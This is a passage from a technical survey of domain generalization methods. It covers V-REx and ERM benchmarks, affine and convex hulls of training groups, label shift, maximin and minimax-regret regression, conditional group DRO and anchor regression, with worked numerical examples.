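| Colored MNIST | 51.5% | 51.8% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.3% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 84.9% |
| Office-Home | 66.5% | 66.4% |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1% | 46.4% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 33.6% |

V-REx matches ERM on the first six datasets but falls far behind on DomainNet. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) lists an even higher DomainNet score for ERM, 44.0%, with IRM and group DRO about as far behind as V-REx. All three methods may trail ERM there because they can sacrifice performance on easy groups, and DomainNet's styles vary a lot in difficulty.

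The Colored MNIST result is well below the original 68.7%, but it is about what one should expect from DomainBed's procedure, which holds out each of the three groups in turn. If the 90% or the 80% group is held out, the training data includes the 10% group. Colour then agrees with the label in about half of the pooled data, so ERM learns shape and can score 75%. If the 10% group is held out, ERM learns colour and scores 10%. The average is 53%, close to what all the methods scored. V-REx could do better with a strong penalty, but on held-back data from the 90% and 80% groups, colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%, so choosing the settings with the highest accuracy there will select a penalty too weak to matter.

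*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that V-REx slightly outperforms ERM when settings are chosen on the test group, scoring 78.1% against 77.6% on VLCS and 87.2% against 86.7% on PACS. A learner facing a new group could not choose settings this way.

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) still reprints the DomainBed figures for PACS and VLCS, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the finding that carefully tuned ERM matches or beats prominent methods as the reason for its own benchmark. On this evidence, penalties on unequal risks work when the training groups vary in the relevant way and the penalty is well tuned, as in the original Colored MNIST experiment. They have no general advantage over ERM on image benchmarks, where the groups hardly overlap.

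### Groups that mix the same hidden components

The affine condition can arise naturally when every group, old or new, is a mixture of the same K hidden components, C₁, …, C_K, in different proportions. Each training group then has a list of K proportions that sum to 1. If K of these lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, every other list of K proportions is a weighted sum of them, with weights that sum to 1 because every list does. So K training groups with linearly independent proportions are enough for their affine hull to contain every mixture of the components. The convex hull contains only mixtures whose proportions are weighted averages of those seen in training.

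In label shift, the best-known example, the components are the distributions of inputs for each outcome, and the proportions are the frequencies of the outcomes. With a yes/no outcome, two training groups with different frequencies are enough to express any new group as an affine combination. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease in one hospital, 30% in another, and 50% in a new one. The new hospital then has weight −1 on the first and 2 on the second. If a classifier misses 20% of sick patients and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones, its error rate is 11% in the first hospital and 13% in the second. In the new hospital it is −11% + 2 × 13% = 15%. A task with ten classes, such as recognising digits, would need ten groups with linearly independent class frequencies.

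The classifier has equal risks in both hospitals only if its miss rate equals its false-alarm rate, because its error is an average of the two, weighted by how common the disease is. Suppose that moving the threshold gives a classifier that errs on 14% of the sick and 14% of the healthy. ERM and group DRO would both select the original classifier, whose errors of 11% and 13% are lower in both training hospitals. But at a hospital where 90% of patients are sick, the original errs on 19% of patients and the adjusted one still on 14%. Krueger and colleagues give a similar example, in which equalizing the risks gives the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over all possible proportions.

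Groups made from the same components also satisfy the coverage condition, as long as every component appears in training. An equal mixture of the two training hospitals has a disease rate of 20%, so the coverage constant for the new hospital is 50/20 = 2.5. Coverage therefore bounds the error at the new hospital by 2.5 × 12% = 30%. The affine weights give the exact error, 15%, but this calculation requires knowing the weights.

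The weights could be estimated from a few unlabelled patients at the new hospital. The classifier predicts disease in 17% of patients at the first hospital and 31% at the second. If it predicts disease in 45% of the new patients, the weights must be −1 and 2, since −17% + 2 × 31% = 45%. This is domain adaptation, however, and it requires the components to be the same at the new hospital.

Affine combinations of the groups can even recover the components. In the hospital example, the distribution of healthy patients is 1.5 times the first hospital's minus 0.5 times the second's. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) studies how to recover the components when nobody knows the proportions or which patients are sick. It looks for affine combinations in which the measured features are independent. If the true components have that property,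 any combination that has it is typically one of them.

Föll, Dubatovka and colleagues (2022), in *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization*, assume more generally that groups share hidden components. In their example, a model must detect tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. The slides vary with patient, staining and imaging, and hospitals may share subtypes of slide in different proportions. Föll and colleagues contrast this with the usual assumption that the test group is a mixture of the training groups. Their assumption is weaker because the test group's proportions may lie outside the range of the training groups' proportions.

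Föll and colleagues also prove that if every component has a positive share in such a group, no other predictor can do at least as well as the group's best predictor on all the components and better on one, because it would then have a lower risk on the mixture. Their method learns a representation and a predictor for each component, then weights the predictors for each new input by the input's similarity to the components. They report consistent improvements on image, text and graph data. These results support the method more than the assumption, because an ensemble of specialised predictors could help for other reasons.

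The assumption fails if one of the components changes in the new group. For example, the new hospital's patients may have a more advanced form of the disease, or its scanner may produce a different kind of image. In general, no weights then reproduce the group's distribution.

### The repeated game with negative weights

The repeated game of Rosenfeld and colleagues becomes much harder for the learner if the adversary may use negative weights. When the adversary can only choose mixtures of the training groups, ERM's regret over T rounds grows like log T. Their Theorem 2 shows that with weights as low as −α, for any α > 0, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T, even if the training groups' risks are all strongly convex and known to the learner.

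The proof uses two groups and a single parameter β. For α = 1, their risks are β² and β⁴ + β²/2. In each round, the adversary looks at the learner's β and responds:

- If |β| < 1, it uses weights 2 and −1, which give the risk 1.5β² − β⁴. This is at least 0 for the learner's β.
- If |β| ≥ 1, it uses the first group alone, so the learner's loss is at least 1.

If the adversary responds in the second way in at least half of the rounds, the learner's total risk is at least T/2. Playing β = 0 in every round would have given a total risk of 0, so the regret is at least T/2. Otherwise, the adversary responds in the first way in more than half of the rounds. In those rounds β = 2 has risk 6 − 16 = −10, and in the others it has risk 4, so its total risk is below −3T. The learner's total risk is at least 0, so the regret exceeds 3T.

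Rosenfeld and colleagues build a regression task with squared error that has these two risks. A squared error can't average −10 over real examples, so the combined group can't be a real distribution. The first group consists of one example and the second of two others, so weights of 2 and −1 give negative probability to both examples in the second group. Since the two groups share no examples, the only real distributions in their affine hull are their mixtures. An adversary that had to present real groups would therefore be back in the easier game.

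More generally, if the loss on each example is convex in the parameters, so is its average over any real distribution, inside or outside the convex hull. Only negative probabilities can then make the risk non-convex. If the loss on each example is also strongly convex, the standard result for strongly convex losses applies to every real group, and ERM's regret again grows like log T. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations may not be distributions and describe them as reweighted risks. The hardness results are about these reweighted risks and don't show that real groups in the affine hull are hard to learn from.

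In Theorem 3, the adversary is weaker because it must choose all its weights before the game starts. Even so, achieving sublinear regret is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The proof uses the largest stable set of a network, which is the largest set of points with no links between them. Let A be the matrix with 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and let β be a list of non-negative numbers, one for each point, that sum to 1. By a known result, the smallest value of βᵀ(I + A)β is 1 divided by the size of the largest stable set. For example, if three points are all linked, the expression is always 1, and the largest stable set has one point. For two unlinked points, the minimum is ½, and the largest stable set has two points.

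The adversary uses two strongly convex risks,

f₁ = βᵀ(V·I + A)β / (1 + α) and f₂ = (V − 1)·βᵀβ / α,

and plays (1 + α)f₁ − αf₂ = βᵀ(I + A)β in every round. A learner with sublinear regret would eventually have an average loss within a factor of two of the minimum, which would give the size of the largest stable set to within a factor of two. Finding even that approximation is NP-hard.

Even with unlimited computing time, regret against this weaker adversary must grow at least like √T (Theorem 4). The adversary cancels the curvature of the risks by adding a quadratic term to one and subtracting it through the other. This leaves an ordinary convex loss, and the problem becomes prediction with expert advice, where √T is a known lower bound. The two risks change with the experts' predictions from round to round, so the proof needs more than two fixed groups. A noisy version of ERM, which adds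 a random linear term to the total risk before minimising it, reaches the √T rate if the learner can solve the non-convex minimisation in each round. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that negative weights make the game exponentially harder computationally but only moderately increase the number of groups the learner must see.

None of the three theorems gives the risk on a single new group. Regret is a total over the whole sequence, so a bad first round adds little to it. Suppose the Colored MNIST test group arrives in every round after the two training groups, and ERM weights all groups seen so far equally. In the first round ERM uses colour and errs on 90% of images. Adding the test group to its data lowers the average agreement between colour and label from 85% to 60%, so in the second round it uses shape and errs on 25%. After nine such rounds the average agreement is below 25%, and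 ERM switches to the reversed colour rule, which errs on 10%. Its average error over a long game approaches the lowest possible, but a hospital that uses a predictor on a new group of patients gets the first round's error.

In the one-round version, the learner also has only m combinations to compare, because with weights of at least −α the worst combination puts the smallest weight on every group but one, as the closed form of MM-REx shows. ERM remains optimal in the repeated game despite its failures in practice, and Rosenfeld and colleagues take this as evidence that reweighting the training groups may be the wrong model of how new groups differ.

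## Mixtures of the outcome rule alone

The hulls in the earlier sections mix whole groups, so the weights apply to inputs and outcomes together. If the new group can supply unlabelled inputs, such as scans that no doctor has read yet, the learner can see how the inputs are distributed and needs an assumption only about the outcome rule. One such assumption is that the new rule is a mixture of the training groups' rules, with the same weights at every input:

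Q(y|x) = q₁P₁(y|x) + … + qₘPₘ(y|x).

The inputs may then shift in any way that the training groups cover. Covariate shift is a special case, because when all groups share one rule, any mixture of their rules is that same rule.

### Fixed weights and weights that vary with the input

A mixture of whole groups also mixes their outcome rules, but the weights vary with the input, as in the density-weighted rule of Mansour and colleagues. A new group can be either kind of mixture without being the other.

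Suppose 90% of hospital A's patients are young, compared with 10% of hospital B's. A disease affects 10% of A's patients and 50% of B's at every age. In an equal mixture of the two hospitals, 90% of the young patients come from A, so 14% of the young have the disease, compared with 46% of the old. Mixing the two hospitals' outcome rules with fixed weights would give the young and the old the same rate, so no such mixture matches the outcome rule of the combined group.

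Suppose half the patients at a new hospital are young and 30% of each age group have the disease. Its outcome rule is an equal mixture of A's and B's. But a mixture of the two hospitals' joint distributions makes half the patients young only if the weights are equal, and equal weights give disease rates of 14% in one age group and 46% in the other. The new hospital's joint distribution is therefore outside both the convex hull and the affine hull of A's and B's.

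Fixed weights make sense if the groups differ in how common a hidden cause is, but within each group it is equally common at every input. For example, if hospitals do not record smoking, and smoking is unrelated to age within each hospital, then the outcome rule for a hospital with 60% smokers is halfway between the rules for hospitals with 40% and 80%. If older patients in the new hospital smoke less than younger ones, fixed weights will generally not reproduce its rule.

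### The predictor nearest zero

With the test inputs fixed, risk is linear in the weights q, so the worst mixture is again a single training group's rule. Group DRO can measure each training group's risk directly, but here the learner has no labelled examples that combine the new inputs with an old rule. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, solve this problem for numerical outcomes. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution T that has the test group's inputs and some fixed-weight mixture of the old rules. They score a predictor f by its reward,

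R_T(f) = E_T[Y² − (Y − f(X))²],

which is the amount by which f's squared error beats that of always predicting zero. If outcomes average zero, the reward is the variance that f explains. They look for the predictor whose lowest reward over the set is as high as possible.

Write fᵢ(x) for the average outcome at x in training group i, and m(x) = q₁f₁(x) + … + qₘfₘ(x) for the average outcome under a mixture. Expanding the squares gives

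R_T(f) = E[2m(X)f(X) − f(X)²],

where the average is over the test inputs. The noise in the outcomes has dropped out. For fixed weights, the best f is m itself, with reward E[m(X)²]. A minimax theorem allows the learner to find the worst weights first, and those are the weights that make E[m(X)²] smallest. The robust predictor is therefore the weighted average of the group models that lies nearest to zero.

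Suppose inputs average zero with variance 1, and each group's model is a straight line through the origin. A predictor with slope b has reward 2bs − b² in a group with slope s. If the training slopes are 1 and 3, the lower of the two rewards is highest at b = 1, where the rewards are 1 and 5. Raising b to 2 would raise the second reward to 8 but lower the first to 0. If the slopes are −1 and 2, their convex hull contains 0, and the best choice is b = 0, because any positive b does worse than predicting zero in the first group and any negative b does worse in the second.

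The guarantee also covers groups far outside the hull. The predictor with slope 1 has reward 2s − 1 in a group with slope s, which is at least 1 whenever s ≥ 1, including s = 10. In general, the robust predictor f* keeps its guaranteed reward of E[f*(X)²] in any group whose average outcomes m(X) satisfy E[m(X)f*(X)] ≥ E[f*(X)²]. This condition defines a half-space that contains the hull.

### When only the averages have to mix

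Wang and colleagues can weaken the assumption because the reward depends on the outcome rule only through the average outcome at each input. The new group's average outcomes must be a fixed-weight mixture of the training groups' averages, but its outcomes can have any spread and shape. The robust predictor stays the same.

The condition is much easier to meet if only the average outcomes must be a mixture. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 1 point per milligram in one country and by 3 in another, with little variation between patients. A mixture of the two rules describes a country where some patients respond by 1 and others by 3. A country where everyone responds by 2 is not such a mixture, but its average response at each dose is a mixture of the other two countries' averages. This weaker condition relies on squared error, and it is no easier to meet for yes/no outcomes, because there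 the average outcome determines the whole distribution.

### Estimating the weights

The learner fits a separate model to each training group, using any method. It then runs all the models on the unlabelled test inputs and computes, for each pair of groups i and j, the average product Γᵢⱼ of the two models' predictions. The weights q minimise the sum of qᵢqⱼΓᵢⱼ over all pairs, which is a standard quadratic programme. The final predictor is the average of the models, weighted by q.

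Errors in the fitted models also distort Γ. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues split each group's data in two, fit a model on one half and measure its errors on the other. They reweight those errors by the density ratio between the test inputs and the group's inputs. The method needs every group's rule at every new input, so each training group must cover the test inputs on its own, which is stricter than requiring the pooled data to cover them.

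In simulations with three to ten training groups, the method had a higher worst-case reward than ERM, importance weighting and group DRO for every number of groups. That result is weak evidence, because the method directly maximises the worst-case reward over the uncertainty set. The comparison with group DRO also involved different types of model, since group DRO used a neural network and the other methods used boosted trees.

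A test on air pollution in Beijing is more informative, since nothing ensured that the assumption held. Wang and colleagues predicted the concentration of fine particles from the weather, training on five monitoring sites and testing on seven others, separately for each season from 2013 to 2016. Their method had the highest reward at the worst test site in every season except winter 2015, when group DRO did slightly better. All the sites are in one city, so the test gives little evidence about larger shifts.

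The method can also use prior knowledge about the weights. In a simulation with four training groups, the new group's true weights were 0.6 on one group and 0.4 divided equally among the other three. Wang and colleagues estimated the weights from a few labelled test examples and allowed only mixtures near that estimate. With 20, 50 or 100 labels, this did better than the default method, which allows all mixtures. A model trained only on the labelled examples also beat the default with 100 labels, but did much worse than the default with 20 or 50. Restricting the weights to a small region around equal weights, which were wrong, did worse than the default.

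### Is predicting nothing sensible?

The nearest-to-zero rule comes from linear regression. *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2014) lets the regression coefficients vary between observations and defines the maximin effect as the coefficients that maximize the worst-case explained variance. The paper shows that this effect is the point nearest zero in the convex hull of the possible coefficients. In one of its examples, two independent inputs have coefficients 1 and η, where η is uniformly distributed between −4 and 6. The maximin effect is (1, 0), which keeps the stable input and drops the one whose effect changes sign. Its reward is 1 for every η. Pooled regression gives (1, 1), whose reward of 2η is higher on average but falls to −8 when η is −4.

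They also predicted the euro–dollar exchange rate one minute ahead from the previous five minutes of 12 financial instruments. The model had 60 coefficients and more than half a million training observations. Ordinary least squares did very well early in the training period, less well later in it, and much worse on the data that followed. The maximin estimator, fitted to three consecutive blocks of the training data, performed more evenly and about as well on the test data as in training. In *Magging*, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2014) developed a version for large data sets that changes only how an analyst averages the results from separate subsets. Wang and colleagues extend the idea from linear models to any kind of model.

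Meinshausen and Bühlmann regard a maximin effect of zero as a sign that standard regression may mislead, since its predictions could be positively or negatively related to the outcomes. They chose zero as the baseline because a model should not do worse than a constant prediction. They also value the effect's stability, since adding a few unusual groups can only leave it unchanged or move it closer to zero.

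The drawback of this stability is that one group can decide the result. If 99 groups have slope 3 and one has slope 0, the maximin effect is 0. The result also depends on where zero is on the outcome's scale. Suppose one model predicts 10° everywhere and another predicts 20°. The rule predicts 10°, but it predicts 20° if temperatures are recorded as differences from 20°. Centring the outcomes removes the arbitrary origin, but the average used for centring then becomes part of the baseline.

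Wang and colleagues allow any fixed function as the baseline instead of zero. The answer is then the point in the hull nearest to that function. The method is still cautious, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann had already pointed out. If the baseline is inside the hull, every other predictor does worse than the baseline in some group, so the method returns the baseline. For example, with training slopes of 1 and 3, it returns a baseline of 1.5 or 2.7 unchanged.

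### Minimax regret

*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common baseline with the best predictor for each group. A predictor's regret on a group is its risk there minus the lowest risk any available predictor achieves there, and the method minimises the largest regret over the training groups. In the straight-line example, the regret of slope b in a group with slope s is (b − s)², so the best choice is the midpoint between the smallest and largest training slopes.

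| Training slopes | Method | Predictor's slope | Reward at the lower slope | Reward at the higher slope | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Maximin | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | Minimax regret | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| −1 and 2 | Maximin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| −1 and 2 | Minimax regret | 0.5 | −1.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

Mo and colleagues argue that minimax regret treats what the groups have in common more sensibly than maximin does. With slopes of −1 and 1, both methods give 0. Adding the same known effect of 2 to every group makes the slopes 1 and 3, and minimax regret then gives 2 while maximin gives 1. They also prove that the minimax-regret predictor's lowest explained variance is below the maximin predictor's by at most the minimax regret. For slopes 1 and 3 the gap equals this limit, since the lowest explained variance is 0 for minimax regret and 1 for maximin, and the minimax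 regret is 1.

Regret on a mixture is never higher than the worst training regret, whether the mixture is of whole groups or only of outcome rules. A mixture's lowest attainable risk is at least the average of its components' lowest risks, because a single predictor has to be used for all of them, so regret on the mixture is at most the average of the components' regrets. The guarantee can also hold outside the hull. In linear regression with the same input covariance in every group, the minimax-regret coefficients are the centre of the smallest ball containing all the groups' coefficients, with distance measured by that covariance. Suppose there are two independent inputs with variance 1, and the training coefficients are (0, 0) and (2, 0). The centre is (1, 0) and the largest regret is 1. A group with coefficients (1, 1) is off the line between the training groups, but its regret is also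 1.

Ordinary squared error, with no baseline, would be a poor substitute for either method, because it favours the noisiest group. If the noise variance in the group with slope 3 is higher by 2 than in the group with slope 1, minimising the worst squared error gives a slope of 2.5, and if it is higher by 4 or more, the slope is 3. (The formula that Wang and colleagues print for two groups makes the weights twice as sensitive to noise as this calculation does, but their general result agrees with it.)

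Wang and colleagues agree that regret removes the effect of noise, and object to it mainly because it can be hard to compute. Finding the minimax-regret predictor is NP-hard if prior knowledge restricts the weights to an arbitrary convex set, though without such a restriction it is a quadratic programme like their own. They also show that when the prior allows only weights within some distance of a central set, measured by how much the predictions change, minimising worst-case regret returns the model at the centre. This holds for any distance, as long as the allowed region stays away from the edges of the hull.

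Which method is better depends on the consequences of errors. If a model would replace a safe default, such as giving every patient the standard dose, predicting no effect is reasonable when the effect could have either sign. If there is no safe default and someone has to choose a slope, zero has no special status, and for slopes of −1 and 2 its worst-case regret is larger than that of 0.5.

### Classification with cross-entropy

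The nearest-to-zero formula depends on squared error, so classifiers need another derivation. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, use the same uncertainty set and minimise the worst cross-entropy over it. They call the method CG-DRO. For a classifier whose scores are linear in the inputs, with coefficients θ, the risk under group i's outcome rule is

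θ·μᵢ + S(θ).

The function S depends only on the test inputs, so the learner can estimate it without labels. The vector μᵢ has one block for each class c except a reference class. Each block is the negative of the average of Pᵢ(Y = c | x) · x over the test inputs. The method needs no other information about the old outcome rules.

The full mixture assumption is therefore stronger than necessary. If the test group's vector μ is a weighted average of the training vectors, the classifier's risk on the test group is the same weighted average of its risks under the training groups' outcome rules, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The test group's outcome rule may differ from every mixture of those rules in ways that do not change μ.

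Cross-entropy needs no separate baseline, because an even guess between the classes has the same loss in every group. The result resembles the nearest-to-zero rule. Suppose no inputs are available, and a disease affects 60% of patients in one group and 90% in another. The prediction with the lowest worst-case loss is 60%, the rate nearest to an even guess. If the rates are 30% and 80%, that prediction is 50%.

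Guo and colleagues estimate each μᵢ by fitting a classifier to the group, applying it to the test inputs and correcting for its errors with density ratios. They then alternate between updating θ to lower the loss and updating the weights to raise it. With d inputs and n examples in the smallest group, the error in θ shrinks at the rate √(d/n) if the μᵢ are linearly independent. In a simulation with two training groups, CG-DRO had a lower worst-case risk than group DRO and ERM at every ratio of group sizes, but this comparison too used the quantity that CG-DRO minimises.

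The estimated coefficients can have a distribution far from normal, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. In simulations with 400 examples from each of two groups, this happened when the groups' true coefficients differed strongly in only a few places, because the estimated weight on one group was then often 0. It also happened when the coefficients were very similar, because the estimated weight could then fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues propose intervals that allow for many slightly perturbed versions of the weights.

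### A method for image classifiers

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) also allows the test inputs to vary, since a few unlabelled images may represent the new group badly. Its method trains a classifier on the test images, using the weighted average of the old classifiers' predicted probabilities as labels. At each step, it shifts the features of each test image by up to a distance ε₁ in the direction that raises the loss. It then puts more weight on the old classifiers whose predictions the new one fits worst, keeping the weights within ε₂ of equal weights, and updates the new classifier.

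The first three tasks in the table transfer between collections of digit images (SVHN contains house numbers and USPS postal digits), with 10 unlabelled test images per class. The other three use test groups in which a cue points to the wrong label. The best competitor is the highest-scoring method that did not train on labelled test data. Competitors and the main version of the new method were tuned with 10 labelled test images per class, while the results in the last column used none.

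| Task | Source data only | Best competitor | New method | New method, no test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN to MNIST | 59.6% | 66.8% | 91.3% | 85.1% |
| MNIST to USPS | 63.4% | 85.4% | 91.2% | 90.5% |
| USPS to MNIST | 60.4% | 87.0% | 93.0% | 87.6% |
| Waterbirds | 48.4% | 61.4% | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| CelebA | 35.5% | 63.0% | 85.0% | 76.0% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.9% | 4.4% | 7.5% | 4.9% |

The gains are large on most tasks, and they persist without labelled test images. But they are not good evidence for the mixture assumption, because every experiment had only one training group. Kim and colleagues created ten artificial groups by sampling at random from that group, each a fifth of its size. They argue that some samples may resemble a hidden subgroup, but this is unlikely at these sizes. A subgroup that makes up 4% of the Waterbirds training data will typically make up between 3.4% and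 4.6% of a sample of about 950 images. The ten classifiers are therefore noisy versions of one outcome rule, and averaging them may help for the same reason ensembles often do.

The paper's analysis partly supports this reading. On the transfer from USPS to MNIST, accuracy depended strongly on ε₁ and hardly at all on ε₂, which controls the mixing. But on the transfer from MNIST to USPS with 100 unlabelled images per class, allowing the weights to vary helped, and accuracy rose as the number of artificial groups increased from two to seven.

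In each of the last three tasks, the test group contains a single class (waterbirds on land, blond men or green zeros), so a classifier that always gave that label would score 100%, and high accuracy does not show that a classifier can tell the classes apart. The training data also contains no examples of these combinations. In this version of Colored MNIST, which uses only the digits 0 and 1, every green training image shows a 1. The outcome rules fitted to the training groups are therefore extrapolations for a green 0, and mixing them cannot supply the missing information. Group DRO scored 73.1% on this task when its training data included labelled green zeros.

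## Linear shifts in seen and unseen directions

The conditions so far restrict a new group's distribution, its outcome rule or its average outcomes. A different kind of condition describes how an outside influence changes a group's data. Suppose every group follows the same two equations:

X = A + N, Y = βX + U.

The outside influence adds A to the inputs, and only A differs between groups. The noise terms N and U have mean zero, are independent of A and have the same joint distribution in every group. They may be correlated, which happens when a hidden cause affects both the inputs and the outcome.

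For example, X could be the dose of a drug, Y a measure of how badly the patient does, and A a hospital's policy on dosing. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, so the hidden severity of the illness raises both N and U. A patient on a high dose is probably very ill if the hospital usually gives low doses, but may be typical if it gives high doses to everybody. The same dose therefore predicts different outcomes in the two hospitals, so the covariate shift assumption fails even though β does not change.

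### A mean shift outside both hulls

Suppose there is one input, N has variance 1, and A is constant within each group: 0 in one training group, 1 in the other and 3 in the test group. The average of X is then 0, 1 and 3. An affine combination of the training groups matches the test average only if its weights are −2 and 3. The average of X² is 1 + A², which is 1 and 2 in the training groups, so these weights give −2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 4, whereas the test group's average is 10. The test group is therefore outside the affine hull. If N is normal, the test inputs are also at total variation distance 0.68 from the nearest mixture of the training groups' inputs, and the coverage constant is infinite.

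Now take any predictor bX. Its residual is

Y − bX = (β − b)A + [(β − b)N + U].

The term in square brackets averages zero and has the same variance V(b) in every group, so the squared-error risk in a group with shift A is

V(b) + (β − b)²A².

This risk is V(b) in the first training group, V(b) + (β − b)² in the second and V(b) + 9(β − b)² in the test group. So for every b, the test risk is 9 times the second training risk minus 8 times the first, and we can calculate it without knowing β.

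This is consistent with the affine determination theorem, which concerns arbitrary bounded losses. The squared error of a line through the origin depends only on the averages of X², XY and Y², and all three change in proportion to A². Weights of 9 and −8 reproduce these three averages in the test group, although no weights reproduce its distribution.

The large weights amplify sampling error. If a predictor's risks on the two training groups are 2 and 2.5, its test risk is 9 × 2.5 − 8 × 2 = 6.5. With normal residuals and 1,000 examples from each group, the standard error of the estimated test risk is about 1.2.

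### Mean residuals

A predictor's mean residual m in a group is the average of Y − bX there, which equals (β − b)A. The risk is V(b) + m², so the shift affects the risk only through m, which is proportional to the shift. In the numerical example, m is √0.5 ≈ 0.71 in the second group. The test group's shift is three times as large, so m is 2.12 there and the risk is 2 + 2.12² = 6.5, as before. Estimating the test risk this way gives a standard error of about 0.6, half that of the first method.

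With several inputs, A has one entry per input, and the mean residual is the sum of (βⱼ − bⱼ)Aⱼ over the inputs j. If the test group's shift is a weighted sum of the training shifts, its mean residual is the same weighted sum of the training mean residuals. Each training risk depends on that group's mean residual only through its square, so it doesn't determine the sign.

Suppose there are two inputs, the training groups have shifts (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and all the noise terms are uncorrelated with variance 1. Consider two predictors, the first with β − b = (1, 1) and the second with β − b = (1, −1). Both have V(b) = 3 and training risks of 3, 4 and 4. In a test group with shift (1, 1), the first predictor's mean residuals from the two shifts add up to 2, so its risk is 3 + 2² = 7. The second predictor's mean residuals cancel, so its risk is 3. The training residuals can be used to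 distinguish the two predictors, but no formula based on the training risks alone can do so.

An intercept causes the same problem with a single input. If a predictor's mean residual is 1 at shift 0 and −1 at shift 1, its two training risks are equal. The mean residual is linear in the shift, so it is −5 at shift 3, and the risk there is V(b) + 25.

Keeping the mean residuals also reduces the number of groups needed. With ten inputs and no intercept, it takes 56 groups to write the risk at every possible shift as a weighted sum of training risks, because a quadratic function of ten variables with no linear terms has 56 coefficients. For the mean residuals, 11 groups are enough, ten shifted and one unshifted.

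In the linear model, a test group's risk can be calculated if its shift lies in the span of the training shifts, meaning it is a weighted sum of them with weights of any size and sign. This condition is much weaker than requiring the group's distribution to lie in the hull of the training distributions.

### Anchor regression

To calculate the test risk, a learner needs the test group's shift. Unlabelled test inputs would supply it, since their average differs from that of an unshifted group by exactly the average of A. Without them, the learner can still protect against every shift up to some size. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, propose a method that does this. An anchor is a variable that records the outside influence, such as the hospital or the experimental batch that an observation came from. When the anchor is a group label, the method chooses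 b to minimise

Σ wₑ · Varₑ(Y − bX) + γ · Σ wₑ · mₑ(b)²,

where wₑ is group e's share of the data, Varₑ is the variance of the residuals within the group, and mₑ is the mean residual. At γ = 1 the two sums add up to the average squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares, which is ERM for linear predictors. A larger γ penalises predictors whose residuals average differently from zero in different groups.

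Their main theorem states that for every b this objective *equals* the worst risk over a set of shifts. A shift v belongs to the set if

vvᵀ ≤ γ · Σ wₑAₑAₑᵀ

in the ordering of matrices, meaning that in no direction does the square of v exceed γ times the average squared training shift. The set is an ellipsoid inside the span of the training shifts. The proof is short. Write u for β − b. The risk at shift v is V(b) + (uᵀv)², and the condition caps (uᵀv)² at γ times the average of (uᵀAₑ)², which is γ times the average squared mean residual. Some v in the ellipsoid reaches the cap.

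Shift size grows with the square root of γ, so γ = 4 covers shifts twice as large as the typical training shift. These groups need not be mixtures of the training groups, and most lie outside the affine hull too.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the method with a hidden cause H. The anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise,

where H and both noise terms are normal with variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, but the best prediction of Y within a group is 2X − A, because a high X is also a sign of a high H. At shift t, the predictor with slope b has the risk

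(1 − b)²t² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1,

and anchor regression chooses b = 1 + 2/(γ + 2). This gives the following risks:

| Method | Slope | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the anchor's effect first (γ = 0) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| Ordinary least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

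Anchor regression with γ = 5 has the lowest possible worst-case risk over shifts up to √5 (about 2.2). The causal coefficient does better only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. As γ grows, anchor regression approaches instrumental variables regression, an older technique that estimates a causal effect using only the variation in X that comes from the anchor.

*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) describes the general form of this limiting case. If groups may shift the inputs arbitrarily far, but never act directly on the outcome or change how it responds to its causes, the causal coefficients have the lowest worst-case risk. The table shows how much using these coefficients increases risk when shifts are moderate.

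The causal coefficients lose even that advantage when the influence acts on something other than the inputs. Suppose the shift t in the same example moves the hidden cause H instead of X. The causal slope of 1 then has a risk of 5 + 4t², while a slope of 2 has a risk of 3 + t², which is lower at every t. Anchor regression can be used without knowing which variable the anchor moves. Trained on data with shifts of ±1 in H, it gives a slope of 2.71 at γ = 5, with a risk of 4.02 + 0.08t². Rothenhäusler and colleagues found the same ordering in a similar example. Their model lets the anchor act on the inputs, the outcome or hidden variables, so their theorem covers this case as long as new shifts act through the same channels.

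### Limits of the penalty

The guarantee holds for any γ the learner picks, but the learner cannot tell from the training data how far the next group will be shifted. Increasing γ also stretches the ellipsoid equally in all the directions it already covers and adds no new ones.

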